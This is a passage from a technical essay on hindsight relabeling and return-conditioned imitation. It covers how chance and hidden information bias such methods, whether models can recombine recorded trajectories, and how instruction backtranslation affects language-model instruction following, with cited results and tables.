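Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a case in which no request works. In an illustrative version, a good action succeeds 99% of the time and a bad action 1% of the time, but past agents took the good action in only 1% of attempts and the bad action in the rest. Success gives a return of 1 and failure a return of 0, so these are the only returns a user can request.

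The two actions produced the same number of successes because the bad action, though less likely to succeed, was tried much more often. A model asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds 50% of the time, when it could succeed 99% of the time. A request for 0 is worse, since nearly all the failures came from the bad action.

The model still does far better than the past agents, who succeeded about 2% of the time. If it could make new attempts and train on those, it would choose the good action 99% of the time after the second round. A model that must learn from a fixed set of recordings can't make new attempts.

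Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved that repeated relabeling stays near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. They studied this case because many environments where these methods have worked well, such as simulated robots, are nearly deterministic.

"Close enough" depends on the data, so this result is compatible with the example above. If past agents still took the good action 1% of the time, but each action misfired only once in 10,000 tries, a single round would make the model choose the good action 99% of the time. The analysis also leaves out errors from limited data and imperfect training, and covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

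### A reward does not remove the bias

Hindsight experience replay can still mistake luck for skill, even though it learns from reward and keeps the original failures in memory. A hockey player's goal doesn't affect how the puck slides, which was the argument for swapping goals, but the relabeler chooses the new goal after seeing where the puck went.

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, show the consequence by adding one action to an environment. The action sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there for the rest of the attempt, so it is a poor way to reach any particular goal. But the relabeler records wherever the agent lands as the goal, which makes the action appear to have worked. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight experience replay overestimates the value of this action for every goal, and in their experiments the agent learned to choose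 it every time.

A rough calculation shows how large the error can be. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of 100 places, and memory holds eight examples with swapped goals for every original example. The action takes the agent to a given goal 1% of the time. In memory, it appears to succeed in all of the swapped examples and 1% of the originals, or about 89% overall, because the swapped successes outnumber the original failures.

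The bias disappears when every action has one fixed result. Blier and Ollivier prove that hindsight experience replay then learns the value of actions without bias, provided that the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. In this case, knowing where an attempt ended doesn't help predict the next step, and Paster and colleagues' theorem uses the same condition. Actions have fixed results in the bit-flipping task and most simulated robot arms, which helps explain why hindsight experience replay works so well on them.

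Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, describe the problem as survivorship bias. If an accident can stop a robot from reaching a place, the relabeler picks that place as a goal only when the accident didn't happen. Agents trained this way underestimate danger and, in one of the paper's simulations, drive through red lights.

Their correction gives each relabeled example a weight. In its simplest form,

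weight = P(goal | before the result) / P(goal | after the result)

Suppose a robot tries to cross a patch of ground that stops it 75% of the time, and is sure to reach its goal if it gets across. Its chance of reaching the goal is 25% before the crossing and 100% after, so a successful crossing gets a quarter of the weight of an ordinary example. Reweighting can't add the missing failures, because no failed crossing is labeled with that goal. USHER therefore mixes in randomly drawn goals, which do appear with failures, and adjusts the weights to match.

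USHER's correction worked in most of the tests where chance mattered. When a simulated robot had to throw a ball to a target with a 50% chance of wind, hindsight experience replay succeeded 55% of the time and USHER 75%. In a simulated navigation task with a shortcut that was sometimes blocked, hindsight experience replay succeeded about 50% of the time and USHER nearly 100%. On the physical version of the navigation robot, USHER reached six of ten goals and hindsight experience replay reached four, but ten trials are too few to draw a firm conclusion. On robot-arm tasks without chance, the two methods performed about equally well.

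USHER needs about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update. Its proof assumes that the agent can see everything that affects what happens next. To use it with written instructions, an engineer would have to estimate how likely the relabeler was to write a given instruction before and after each step.

### When the agent can't see what the expert saw

Hidden information can mislead a model in the same way as chance. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize inside and the other with a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model then learns from recordings of the expert that leave out what the expert knew. They show each box opened equally often, with a prize every time.

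When someone asks this model for the prize, it picks a box at random and gets the frog half the time, even though nothing random happened after the prize went into its box. The model copied the expert's movements without knowing, as the expert did, which box held the prize.

The model also becomes overconfident. In the recordings, an opened box always contains the prize, so once the model has chosen a box, it predicts a prize with certainty. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which would be reasonable if the expert had chosen. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

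They extend the argument to models that receive a desired outcome as input. In the data, the outcome is evidence about hidden facts. For example, a person who won the prize probably had good reason to open that box. A user's request for the prize is not evidence of this kind, but the model treats it as if it were.

To show the effect over several steps, Ortega and colleagues simulated an expert playing five slot machines. The best machine paid 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert, who knew which was best, chose it 60% of the time. In two of three runs, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on a wrong one because it had picked that machine early on. When the model learned only from the payoffs from its choices, it ended up mostly on the best machine in all three runs. Three runs only illustrate the effect, but the mathematics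 behind it doesn't depend on them.

A model can learn to treat its choices correctly if an expert watches its attempts and shows at each step what they would have done. A fixed set of recordings generally isn't enough, because once the model chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recording no longer shows what would happen next. Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem in 2021. They also note that the effect is negligible when the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew, as they would here if the box were glass.

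### Where do language models meet chance?

A language model writes answers in a deterministic environment, as Russo notes, because a word added to the page stays there. If an instruction concerns only the text itself, such as its length or whether it is in verse, the model controls everything that matters, and Paster and colleagues' condition holds. Chance can then enter only through how the relabeler describes the text, as in the library example in the previous section.

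Hidden information is harder to rule out. A relabeler might attach the question "How did the council vote last night?" to a news report by someone who was in the room. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to report votes it has no information about. Ortega and colleagues make a similar argument about conversation. They imagine a restaurant's chatbot that announces cheeseburgers. The customer tells it that the menu has tacos, but it later announces cheeseburgers again because it treats its own earlier sentence as evidence. They offer this as an illustration and did not test a language model.

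Chance becomes a serious factor when a language model acts as an agent, because websites change, tools fail and users answer unpredictably. Suppose an agent books restaurant tables without checking whether they are free, and the site silently assigns another time if they aren't. A user asks for seven o'clock and gets nine. The relabeler changes the request to "book a table for nine o'clock", which turns the attempt into a success. If this happens often enough, the training data will contain thousands of unchecked bookings, all at exactly the time in the rewritten request. A second model that confirms whether each request fits the result, as in Ding's method, will approve them all because the rewritten requests do fit.

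This example applies the theorems to a plausible case. The experimental evidence for language models is less direct. A direct test would train one model on relabeled attempts with random tool failures and another on attempts without them, then compare the two on the original requests, but the closest studies measure something else.

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether chance outcomes affect the lessons that agents write for themselves. In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent could use either of two tools, one of which had a better record. A language model read about a single earlier run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then saw the lesson and the complete record of both tools, and chose a tool. When the better tool had failed by chance in that earlier run, the 11 models tested chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time after reading the lesson,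 compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note.

Most of the effect of bad luck came from tasks where the record didn't state that failures were independent, so a recent failure could reasonably suggest a fault. Six models clearly showed the effect, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it stayed below 10 percentage points in the Claude and GPT-6 models. Telling the writer to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand reduced the rate of wrong choices from 11.6% to 7.5%.

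So current models can turn one chance event into advice that later misleads them, even when they can see better evidence. But this error is the opposite of the one relabeling should cause. Imitating relabeled attempts gives too much credit to lucky successes, whereas in Nakayashiki's experiment, lessons from a lucky success of the worse tool had almost no effect. The models in that experiment were also reading a note that they could weigh against the record, but a model trained on lucky attempts has no such record to consult.

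There is better evidence that training data contain successes of doubtful quality. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which coding agents had fixed a software problem and passed the tests. They classed 10.7% as "lucky passes", meaning that the agent had used poor working methods, such as retrying blindly or never checking the result. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model. Datasets for training coding agents commonly keep every run that passes, so they would include these. However, some of these runs might pass every time if repeated, and Sahoo and colleagues did not test the effect of training models on them.

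Researchers who train agents with reward have begun to correct for luck directly. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) includes a simulated test in which an agent first chooses between two branches. One rewards it half the time whatever it does, and the other rewards it more if it acts well 98 steps later. An older method, hindsight credit assignment, judges actions by how probable they look once the outcome is known. It fails this test because both branches end in the same final observation, which doesn't show which branch the agent chose.

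One way to separate luck from skill is to expose competing attempts to the same random events. If two attempts at a task face identical tool failures, any difference in their results must come from the agent's choices. But sharing the noise can also make training updates more variable. In an exact calculation in *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) for eight attempts at a one-step task with 10% noise in the outcome, sharing the noise more than doubled the variance of the training update, although it made the comparison between two actions slightly more precise.

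*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) introduces a method that returns to a single decision, tries a different action and keeps the later chance events the same. For the booking agent, this would mean rerunning the evening with a check for free tables and comparing the results. The method works only if the tools give the same answer every time or their answers are stored. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, avoid the rerun by training a model to predict what another action would have led to under the same chance events. Both methods give the agent an estimate of what would have happened if it had acted differently, which a relabeled recording doesn't contain.

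## Can a model trained on relabeled data do what no past attempt did?

A relabeler can only write instructions for outputs that exist, but users will also ask for things that past attempts rarely or never achieved. For example, a delivery robot might have a large archive of recorded trips. One user might ask for a route that past robots managed once in a million trips, and another might want a delivery faster than any in the archive. A third might ask for a trip that requires recombination, because past robots covered its two halves only on separate trips. A model can fail at all of these requests even if every action has one fixed result. A method that helps with one of them may not help with another.

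### A result that past agents rarely achieved

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with no randomness in which imitation needs a very large amount of data. An attempt lasts *H* steps, and on the first step the agent enters one of two rooms. In the good room, one action earns a reward of 1 each time the agent takes it. In the mediocre room, the equivalent action earns 0.5. After any other action, the agent earns nothing more. Past agents entered the two rooms equally often, but they took the rewarded action only 10% of the time in the good room, compared with 50% in the mediocre one.

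The best plan is to enter the good room and take the rewarded action at every step. Suppose a user asks a return-conditioned model for a return of 3. To earn exactly 3 in the good room, past agents had to take the rewarded action three times in a row and then stop, which had a probability of 0.1³ × 0.9, or 0.09%. In the mediocre room, they had to take it six times in a row and then stop, which had a probability of 0.5⁶ × 0.5, or 0.78%. About 90% of the attempts that earned 3 therefore took place in the mediocre room, so the model goes there about 90% of the time.

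When asked for 4, the model goes there 96% of the time. It reliably chooses the good room only when asked for more than *H*/2, which the mediocre room can't give. Past agents got that much in fewer than one in 10<sup>*H*/2</sup> attempts, or fewer than one in ten billion for a 20-step task.

Yet 5% of the attempts show the rewarded action in the good room, and *temporal-difference learning*, another kind of algorithm, can learn the best plan from those. It estimates the value of an action as the reward the action earned plus the current estimate for the situation it led to. The rewarded action leads back to the good room, so each update can add another future reward to the estimate. This method needs examples of every useful step, but they can come from different attempts.

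For the general case, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far a model trained on limited data falls short of one trained on unlimited data:

shortfall ≤ (*C*/α) × *H*² × √(2*L*)

Here α is the coverage, which must now hold in every situation, not just at the start. *C* is the largest factor by which the ideal return-conditioned policy visits any situation more often than past agents did, and *L* is the excess training loss. This shortfall is in addition to any shortfall due to chance.

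The bound shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of attempts, so if coverage falls from 10% to 1%, keeping the same guarantee takes 10,000 times as many attempts. The fourth root may be an artefact of the proof, so the number actually needed could be lower. But the two rooms show that poor coverage can still require an enormous number of attempts.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also simulated a dot moving on a plane. The training data were random walks that drifted toward the top right. When the reward rose gradually toward a goal in the centre, return-conditioned models did well. The researchers then surrounded the goal with a ring of penalties. The ring covered more ground than the goal, so a walk that reached the goal usually lost more than it gained. Almost no walk had a positive return, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one.

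### A result better than any on record

A user can ask a return-conditioned model for any total reward, including one that no past agent reached. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, tested several target rewards on a simple network that Emmons and colleagues designed. The tasks were to make three simulated bodies run or hop. The scores below are averages over the three bodies, on a scale where 0 matches random action and 100 matches an expert.

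| Recorded attempts | Request: 70 | Request: 90 | Request: 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent of medium skill | 55 | 52 | 44 |
| An agent's training history up to medium skill | 36 | 37 | 22 |
| A medium agent and an expert | 72 | 85 | 101 |

Requesting a higher score raised the model's actual score when the training data included recordings of an expert, but without those recordings, raising the request from 90 to 110 lowered the actual score on all six tasks.

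Even when the training data include an expert, raising the requested score doesn't raise the model's actual score steadily. Emmons and colleagues used recordings of a medium-skilled agent and an expert to train a model to walk, then requested a range of scores. When they requested 100, the model scored about 70, and when they requested 110, it scored about 105. Its scores clustered around the levels of the two recorded agents, with nothing in between, so the requested score seems to select which agent the model copies.

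A model can meet an unprecedented request without using the request at all. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded one set of attempts that went from a starting area to the top of a walled space and missed the goal. Another set began on the left and reached the goal. No attempt from the starting area had earned the reward, so the model had never seen a request for it from there. The model, a simple network, still did almost as well as methods that learn values.

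The researchers then added attempts that left the starting area to the right, and the network failed. In the first dataset, it had done what past agents usually did at the start, which happened to take it to a place where other recordings showed the way to the goal. Once the usual move led elsewhere, the network went there despite the request. A Decision Transformer failed even on the first dataset, because it takes the history of the attempt as input and every recorded attempt with that history had continued to the top.

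Liu and colleagues propose updating the request at each step of an attempt. Their method looks up the highest return that any recorded attempt went on to earn from the current situation and asks the model for that, instead of subtracting rewards from the original request.

Suppose three recorded attempts pass through the same room halfway. They earn 5, 1 and 6 before the room and 2, 4 and 0 after it, for totals of 7, 5 and 6. A standard model given a target of 7 repeats the first attempt. The new rule also starts with the first attempt, because 7 is the highest recorded total. In the room, however, it changes the target to 4, the most any attempt earned from there, and follows the second attempt. This gives a total of 9, which is higher than any past attempt's.

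The best combination is 6 followed by 4, which the rule misses because the attempt that started best finished badly. Liu and colleagues prove that their rule does at least as well as any standard sequence of requests, and that a version that plans several switches between attempts can find the best combination in the data. These guarantees make sense only where actions have fixed results, since elsewhere the highest recorded return may be due to luck.

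The rule also has to pick out rare successes. In a simulation where 10% of the recordings showed the way to the goal, the agent succeeded when it aimed near the 95th percentile of recorded returns. When 1% did, it failed aiming at the 90th percentile and succeeded aiming at the 99th.

On nine running and hopping tasks, the simple network's average score was 58 with the best single request and 67 with the rule. A method that also learns values reached 90. In medium-sized mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the score stayed below 1 out of 100 with or without the rule. The return in those mazes is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so a request for 1 gives no information about the route.

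### A familiar start and a familiar goal

Asking for a place can work better than asking for a score, but it raises the problem of recombination. At a crossroads, for example, some past agents entered from the south and left by the north, and others entered from the west and left by the east. A user then asks the model to go from the south to the east. Past agents covered both halves of this route many times, but no recording shows an agent entering from the south and leaving by the east.

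*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* defines the problem by comparing two ways of choosing a start *s* and a goal *g*. In training, *g* is a place that came after *s* in the same recording. In the test, *g* is a place that the pooled policy could reach from *s*, where the pooled policy picks a new past agent to copy at every step, from among those that passed through the current place. The quantity of interest is

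average success on test pairs − average success on training pairs

and a model that recombines well has a difference near zero.

At the crossroads, the pooled policy turns north half the time and east half the time, so half of its trips that start in the south finish in the east. None of the recorded trips do, and collecting more recordings would not change that. This difference is easy to overlook because the pooled policy visits each place exactly as often as the recorded agents did and differs only in how often it pairs each start with each finish.

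The experiments support this argument. The researchers collected new maze data in which each past agent kept to its own region and the regions overlapped only slightly. A goal-conditioned Decision Transformer and the simple network both struggled to travel between regions. Increasing the data tenfold, to 10 million steps, barely helped the transformer, and adding layers made no difference.

The models that did succeed were ignoring the instruction. The researchers trained a Decision Transformer ten times on a maze with five places, and three of the ten models completed the unseen trip. Those three had learned to make the usual first move from the starting place, whatever the goal, while the other seven had learned to make the usual move for the requested goal, wherever they were. The 30% success rate is therefore not evidence of even a weak ability to recombine. When the researchers changed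 the recordings so that the right first move depended on the goal, all ten models failed.

This also casts doubt on earlier successes. The D4RL benchmark includes mazes that its designers meant to test recombination. Emmons and colleagues built a goal-conditioned imitator that averaged 54 out of 100 on these mazes, slightly above the 51 of conservative Q-learning, a temporal-difference method. They found this surprising and speculated that the spatial information in the goals had helped. But according to *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, most of the benchmark's test pairs already occur in its training data. The recorded robots also tended to move in the same direction in any given part of the maze, so a model could often ignore the goal and still go the right way.

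### Training on goals that the attempt never reached

If the trouble is that certain pairs never occur, one remedy is to create them. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* does this with *temporal goal augmentation*:

1. Take a recorded action with its relabeled goal, such as the first step from the south with the crossroads as the goal.
2. Find a situation close to that goal in any recording, such as an agent from the west arriving at the crossroads.
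3. Replace the goal with a place that the second agent reached later, such as the eastern exit.

The model now has an example of leaving the south to reach the east. With this change, the simple network improved on five of six mazes. It also improved on a task with two keys worth 1 each, where the experimenters requested a return of 2 although every past agent had collected only one key. Across all tests, augmentation multiplied performance by up to 2.5.

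This stretches the idea of relabeling, because the new instruction describes something the attempt never did but could have done if it had continued differently. To write such instructions, the relabeler has to judge which situations are interchangeable. The method uses plain distance, but two points on opposite sides of a wall can be close without being interchangeable. A single replacement also joins only two recordings, and a long trip may require joining many.

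Another approach keeps the same goals but changes how the network represents them. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) adds a second training objective to imitation. The network must use its representation of the current situation to predict its representation of a situation some random number of steps later. Places that follow one another then tend to get similar representations. The representation of the eastern exit becomes similar to that of the crossroads, so a model that has learned to get from the south to the crossroads is more likely to set out correctly when its goal is the eastern exit.

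They tested this on OGBench, a newer benchmark that includes recordings of trips at most four maze cells long and tests on much longer ones. Average success over eight tasks rose from 26% to 35%. For a four-legged robot in a large maze, it rose from 3% to 19%. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the researchers tuned the strength of the new objective separately for each task. On tasks with camera images, the average rose only from 34% to 37%, and in a giant maze, every method they tried scored zero on the most distant goals.

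The largest gains so far come from generating goals. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict where the pooled policy would end up after a given action. The model learns partly by temporal differences, so its predictions can cross from one recording to another any number of times. Half of the imitator's training examples use the predicted places as goals. The table gives average success rates on OGBench.

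| Tasks | Plain imitation | Goals generated without temporal differences | Goals generated with temporal differences | Best value-learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, moving a dot | 31% | 37% | 79% | 58% |
| Mazes, four-legged robot with camera images | 29% | 40% | 56% | 69% |
| Moving blocks and pressing buttons | 13% | not reported | 52% | 29% |

In the giant maze, the dot's success rate rose from 0% to 54%. For the blocks and buttons, each training recording showed a single action, such as one button press, while the tests required several in sequence. Trained on these recordings, the imitator with generated goals did better than the 44% that plain imitation reached with long recordings of the same tasks. A different imitation network reached 45% on camera images without generated goals, which makes the gain there less impressive.

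Generating more goals of the usual kind helped much less than generating goals that cross between recordings. The imitator can therefore combine parts of different recordings, but mainly because another model has already joined them using temporal differences. Lawson and colleagues also prove that, if predictions are perfect and all goals are generated, their method amounts to one round of improvement over the pooled policy, based on values that include trips no single agent made.

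### Would a larger network manage without help?

Most models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. Large pretrained networks might generalise where small ones don't, and so might not need special goals or objectives.

*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this. Its agents carry boxes around a grid and learn the value of each action. Some use temporal differences, and others use Monte Carlo methods, which learn only from what followed in the same attempt. One group of agents was trained to move boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the temporal-difference agent was almost perfect and the Monte Carlo agents did far worse. With four boxes, the temporal-difference agent's success rate fell to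 0%. It often carried one box toward the final quarter too early, which created an arrangement it had never seen.

Other agents trained on moving two boxes while a third was already in place, and then had to move all three. They had seen every arrangement in this test during training, but not the same pairings of start and goal. Most of the Monte Carlo agents did nearly as well in this test as the temporal-difference ones. Replacing a two-layer network with one of eight much wider layers helped both kinds of agent, and network size mattered more than the choice of method.

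So temporal differences are neither necessary for recombination nor always sufficient, and size can help. But Bortkiewicz and colleagues studied agents on a small grid that learn values and keep collecting new attempts. None imitated a fixed set of relabeled recordings. Adding layers to a transformer trained by imitation made no difference, which is some evidence against size helping imitation, although that transformer had only three layers to begin with. The robot models that Fang and colleagues tested are much larger and pretrained, yet even the best usually failed at new tasks in familiar scenes. Large language models, however, regularly answer requests that combine constraints in new ways.

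The reply is more plausible for some requests than for others. Imitation doesn't determine what a model should do when given a start and a goal that never occurred together, so the answer depends on what the network has already learned. A pretrained model that can interpret maps could infer that the route from the south to the east goes through the crossroads.

In the task with two rooms, the trend in the data leads to the wrong choice. The model chooses the mediocre room 58%, 78%, 90% and 96% of the time when asked for 1, 2, 3 and 4, respectively. A larger network would fit this trend more closely, and if it extended the trend to a request that only the good room can meet, it would almost always choose the mediocre room. To choose correctly, it would have to infer how each room gives rewards instead of following what past agents did.

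To test the reply fairly, experimenters would train a large pretrained model on relabeled recordings with certain pairs of start and goal held out. They would then have to check that changing the goal changes the model's first move, since the five-place maze shows that a model can reach a new goal without using that goal to choose its moves.

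## Do instructions written for existing texts make language models follow instructions better?

Judges tend to prefer the answers of models trained by instruction backtranslation. The evidence that these models also follow specific instructions more closely is weaker, and the best of it comes from methods that change the answers as well as the instructions.

### From half a million web passages to 42,000 pairs

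Li and colleagues generated instructions for half a million web passages, each taken from under a heading on a web page. They kept about 42,000 of the resulting pairs after two rounds of curation, the second with an improved scoring model. They trained LLaMA, a language model from Meta that could continue a text but had not been trained to answer requests. The process started with human-written pairs from the crowdsourced Open Assistant project, which they called seed data.

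For a passage about diamonds, the relabeler wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." For an advertisement from a sports coaching business, it wrote a request in which the owner asked what to include in materials for parents.

In a test called AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compared the new model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model and chose the better answer to each. The 65-billion-parameter backtranslation model won 83.7% of the comparisons. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 examples from Open Assistant, won 71.8%, and LIMA, trained on 1,000 hand-picked examples, won 62.7%. In a separate evaluation, people's preferences roughly agreed with GPT-4's. So relabeling helped more than adding examples from the same human source, Open Assistant.

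The gain depended on both curation and seed data. When Li and colleagues trained on candidate pairs without scoring them, adding more pairs did not improve the model. Curated pairs alone improved the model, and adding more improved it further, but they did no better than seed pairs alone. Training on curated and seed pairs together produced the large improvement. Li and colleagues suggest that the seed pairs show how an assistant answers, while the web pairs widen the range of requests and answers.

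The curation made many mistakes. One of the researchers graded 250 candidate pairs and judged 20% of them to be good. Of the pairs that the first scoring model picked, 44% were good, and it found only 9% of all the good pairs. In the second round, 52% of the picks were good, and they included 44% of all the good pairs. About half the selected pairs were therefore poor by the researcher's standard, yet training on such a selection still helped.

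The scoring instructions may explain why. Only answers written from an AI assistant's perspective can get the top two scores, so a complete and helpful answer that reads like a blog post gets a 3. Curation therefore selected for an assistant's voice as well as for a good match between instruction and answer, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show how much the model would have gained from training on the answers alone, which is the question behind response tuning.

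### Is the preferred answer also the obedient one?

One answer that Li and colleagues present as an improvement is wrong. The user asks for the average speed of a man who jogs around a three-mile course twice, in 20 and then 25 minutes. The correct answer is 8 miles per hour. The model trained only on seed data left out the second lap's distance and answered 4. The model trained with the web pairs counted both laps but divided six miles by 45 minutes as if that gave miles per hour, and answered 13.33.

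AlpacaEval compares answers on overall quality, so a model can score higher by writing clearer or more detailed answers without following instructions more exactly. Other tests use constraints that a program can check. The best known, IFEval, has 541 requests, each with one to three such constraints, mostly about wording and format.

Two models can be nearly equal on one kind of score and differ on the other. In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared their model with Zephyr, which is also built on Mistral 7B. After an adjustment for answer length, the two had almost the same AlpacaEval win rate, at 13.3% and 13.2%, but on IFEval their model scored 54.5% and Zephyr scored 45.4%.

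Training can even raise one score while lowering the other. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) finetuned the same base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on many datasets. Two of them, LongWriter and Condor, raised its writing score by more than 7 points but lowered its score on checkable constraints by almost 4.

A high IFEval score is better evidence of instruction following than a high win rate, though an answer can satisfy a constraint by accident. Mistral 7B scored 25% on IFEval before any instruction training. A stricter test would repeat each request without its constraint and count how often the answer satisfies the constraint anyway.

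### Vague instructions and detailed ones

A relabeler can write an instruction that fits a text perfectly but leaves out most of what makes the text distinctive. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* while trying to do without seed data. They used a crude rule that classified paragraphs with a question mark as questions and all others as answers. After a language model had tidied both kinds, one model wrote answers to the questions and another wrote questions for the answers. Each then learned to reconstruct the tidied originals from what the other had written, so the other's writing served only as input and never as a training target.

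On dialogue logs and how-to articles, this did slightly better than training on complete pairs. It scored 52.0 against 51.7 for the dialogues and 51.1 against 51.0 for the articles. The base model scored 47.1. These scores are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of how well a model follows instructions.

On Dolly, a dataset with many kinds of task, the method scored 51.0, compared with 53.5 for complete pairs. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to generic instructions that lacked details of the original tasks. GPT-4o mini still gave the invented Dolly pairs an average of 9.9 out of 10 for how well their questions and answers matched. A vague instruction matches its answer well, so rating the match can't detect missing details. Further rounds of training made the instructions more specific and narrowed the gap.

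Researchers can instead ask the relabeler for detailed instructions. In *Suri*, Pham, Sun and Iyyer (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write an instruction for each of 20,000 stories, book excerpts and web texts of 2,000 to 5,000 words. Each instruction included about ten constraints on content and style. People checked 30 of the instruction-text pairs and found that the texts fully satisfied 87% of the constraints and partly satisfied the rest.

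Pham and colleagues also made a corrupted copy of each instruction, with its constraints edited so that the text no longer satisfied them. This gives the model something that ordinary relabeled data lack, namely an instruction that the text fails to follow. If *y* is the text, *x*⁺ the matching instruction and *x*⁻ the corrupted one, training minimises

imitation loss − 0.4 × log σ( log [ odds(y | x⁺) / odds(y | x⁻) ] )

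where odds(*y*|*x*) is *P*(*y*|*x*) / (1 − *P*(*y*|*x*)) and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second term becomes smaller as the text becomes more probable under the right instruction than under the wrong one. Both probabilities concern the same long and individually improbable text, so by Bayes' rule its overall frequency almost cancels out, and what remains is the effect of the instruction.

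The training did make the model more sensitive to instructions. Pham and colleagues measured how often the model assigned a text a higher probability with its correct instruction than with the corrupted one. With a single constraint, the starting model did so 62.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% after ordinary imitation and 98.4% after training with corrupted instructions.

That sensitivity barely carried over to what the models wrote. Readers examined 30 outputs from each of the two trained models, with 321 constraints in all. The model trained by ordinary imitation fully satisfied 67% of them, and the model trained with corrupted instructions 68%. Readers preferred the second model's writing, mostly because it incorporated the constraints more coherently. They did not rate the original model, so it is unclear how much either kind of training improved compliance. Qi and colleagues later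 tested the second model on IFEval, where it scored 54.7%, slightly below the 56.5% of a newer version of the model it had started from.

Qi and colleagues used relabeling only for the constraints. They took existing pairs of requests and answers and had Llama 3 70B list constraints that each answer already satisfied. For properties such as length, a short program counted the words and wrote a range that contained the total. Such a program makes no labeling errors, unlike the relabeler in the earlier library example. The full process produced 13,500 examples with about seven constraints each.

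One argument for writing an answer without constraints, then adding constraints that fit it to the instruction, is that having to follow constraints can make the answer worse. In a test with 100 requests, Llama 3 70B's answers got full marks for qualities such as coherence less often when the requests included the constraints.

The table compares the resulting model with two alternatives, all built on Mistral 7B. FollowBench tests models on requests with one to five constraints each, and programs or GPT-4 check whether the responses meet them.

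| Source of the training data | IFEval | FollowBench, 1–2 constraints | FollowBench, 3–5 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction training | 25.2 | 15.5 | 6.5 |
| Request and constraints both written from the answer | 52.7 | 55.4 | 29.3 |
| Constraints added to an existing pair | 54.5 | 59.1 | 32.8 |
| Constraints written first, then GPT-4's answer | 53.9 | 51.9 | 40.2 |

Relabeling only the constraints worked a little better than relabeling everything. Compared with training on data in which the constraints were written before the responses, it did better on simple requests and clearly worse on complicated ones. The models also differ in other ways, and all the relabeled constraints were mixed with real ChatGPT conversations for training, so the rise from 25 to 54 on IFEval isn't due to relabeling alone. Qi and colleagues attribute their model's weakness to style, because few existing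 answers sound like Shakespeare and relabeling therefore produced few constraints requiring that style.

### When the answer changes too

All the methods so far leave the answer more or less as they found it. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, added a step in which Llama 2 70B Chat received the web text and its invented instruction, and rewrote the text into a better reply. They then finetuned Llama 2 70B on about 51,000 pairs of each kind and measured its AlpacaEval win rate:

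| Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Curated, original text | 87.4% |
| Uncurated, rewritten text | 90.5% |
| Curated, rewritten text | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than curation. It also worked better than having Llama 2 70B Chat answer the same instructions without the web text. With 25,600 pairs of each kind, the rewritten answers led to a win rate of 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for answers written from scratch, which suggests that the web text itself contributed information.

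However, rewriting changes what the experiment tests, because it lets the instruction influence the answer. In one published example, the web text is an article full of statistics about San Jose's little-used light railway, and the invented instruction is to explain why nobody rides the train there. The rewritten version turns the statistics into an explanation and adds that the railway covers a limited area, a reason the article doesn't give. Plain relabeling leaves the answer unchanged, so the gains from rewriting are partly gains from ordinary instruction data.

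Peng and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison on checkable constraints. They collected web texts on the humanities and social sciences, and had a model write instructions for them that specified the genre, length, main points, structure and narrative voice. To check consistency, they had a model answer each instruction without seeing the text, and kept the pair only if this answer and the text agreed on the main points. Finally, a model wrote a new answer using the text as a source, and followed the instruction wherever the text conflicted with it.

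For comparison, they reproduced LongForm, a 2023 method in which a language model writes a simpler instruction for each text. Each score below is the average of Qwen3-8B-Base's results on IFEval and Collie, another test of constraints, after training on about 230,000 pairs.

| Training data | Constraint score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.2 |
| LongForm's method | 10.9 |
| Detailed instructions | 38.7 |
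| Detailed instructions and consistency check | 38.7 |
| The same, with fresh answers | 47.7 |
| Real conversations between users and ChatGPT | 39.0 |

Training with LongForm's method cut compliance to about a third of the base model's level. This is a single result from researchers testing a rival method, but it is the clearest evidence here that fitting instructions to texts can do harm. The model likely learned to answer any request with something resembling a web document, whatever the constraints. Detailed instructions avoided this drop and worked about as well as real conversations.

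The consistency check did not improve compliance, although it raised the average across the study's 16 benchmarks from 51.3 to 55.2. The fresh answers produced the largest further gain. Peng and colleagues also compared types of answer directly and concluded that the original texts were unsuitable as answers.

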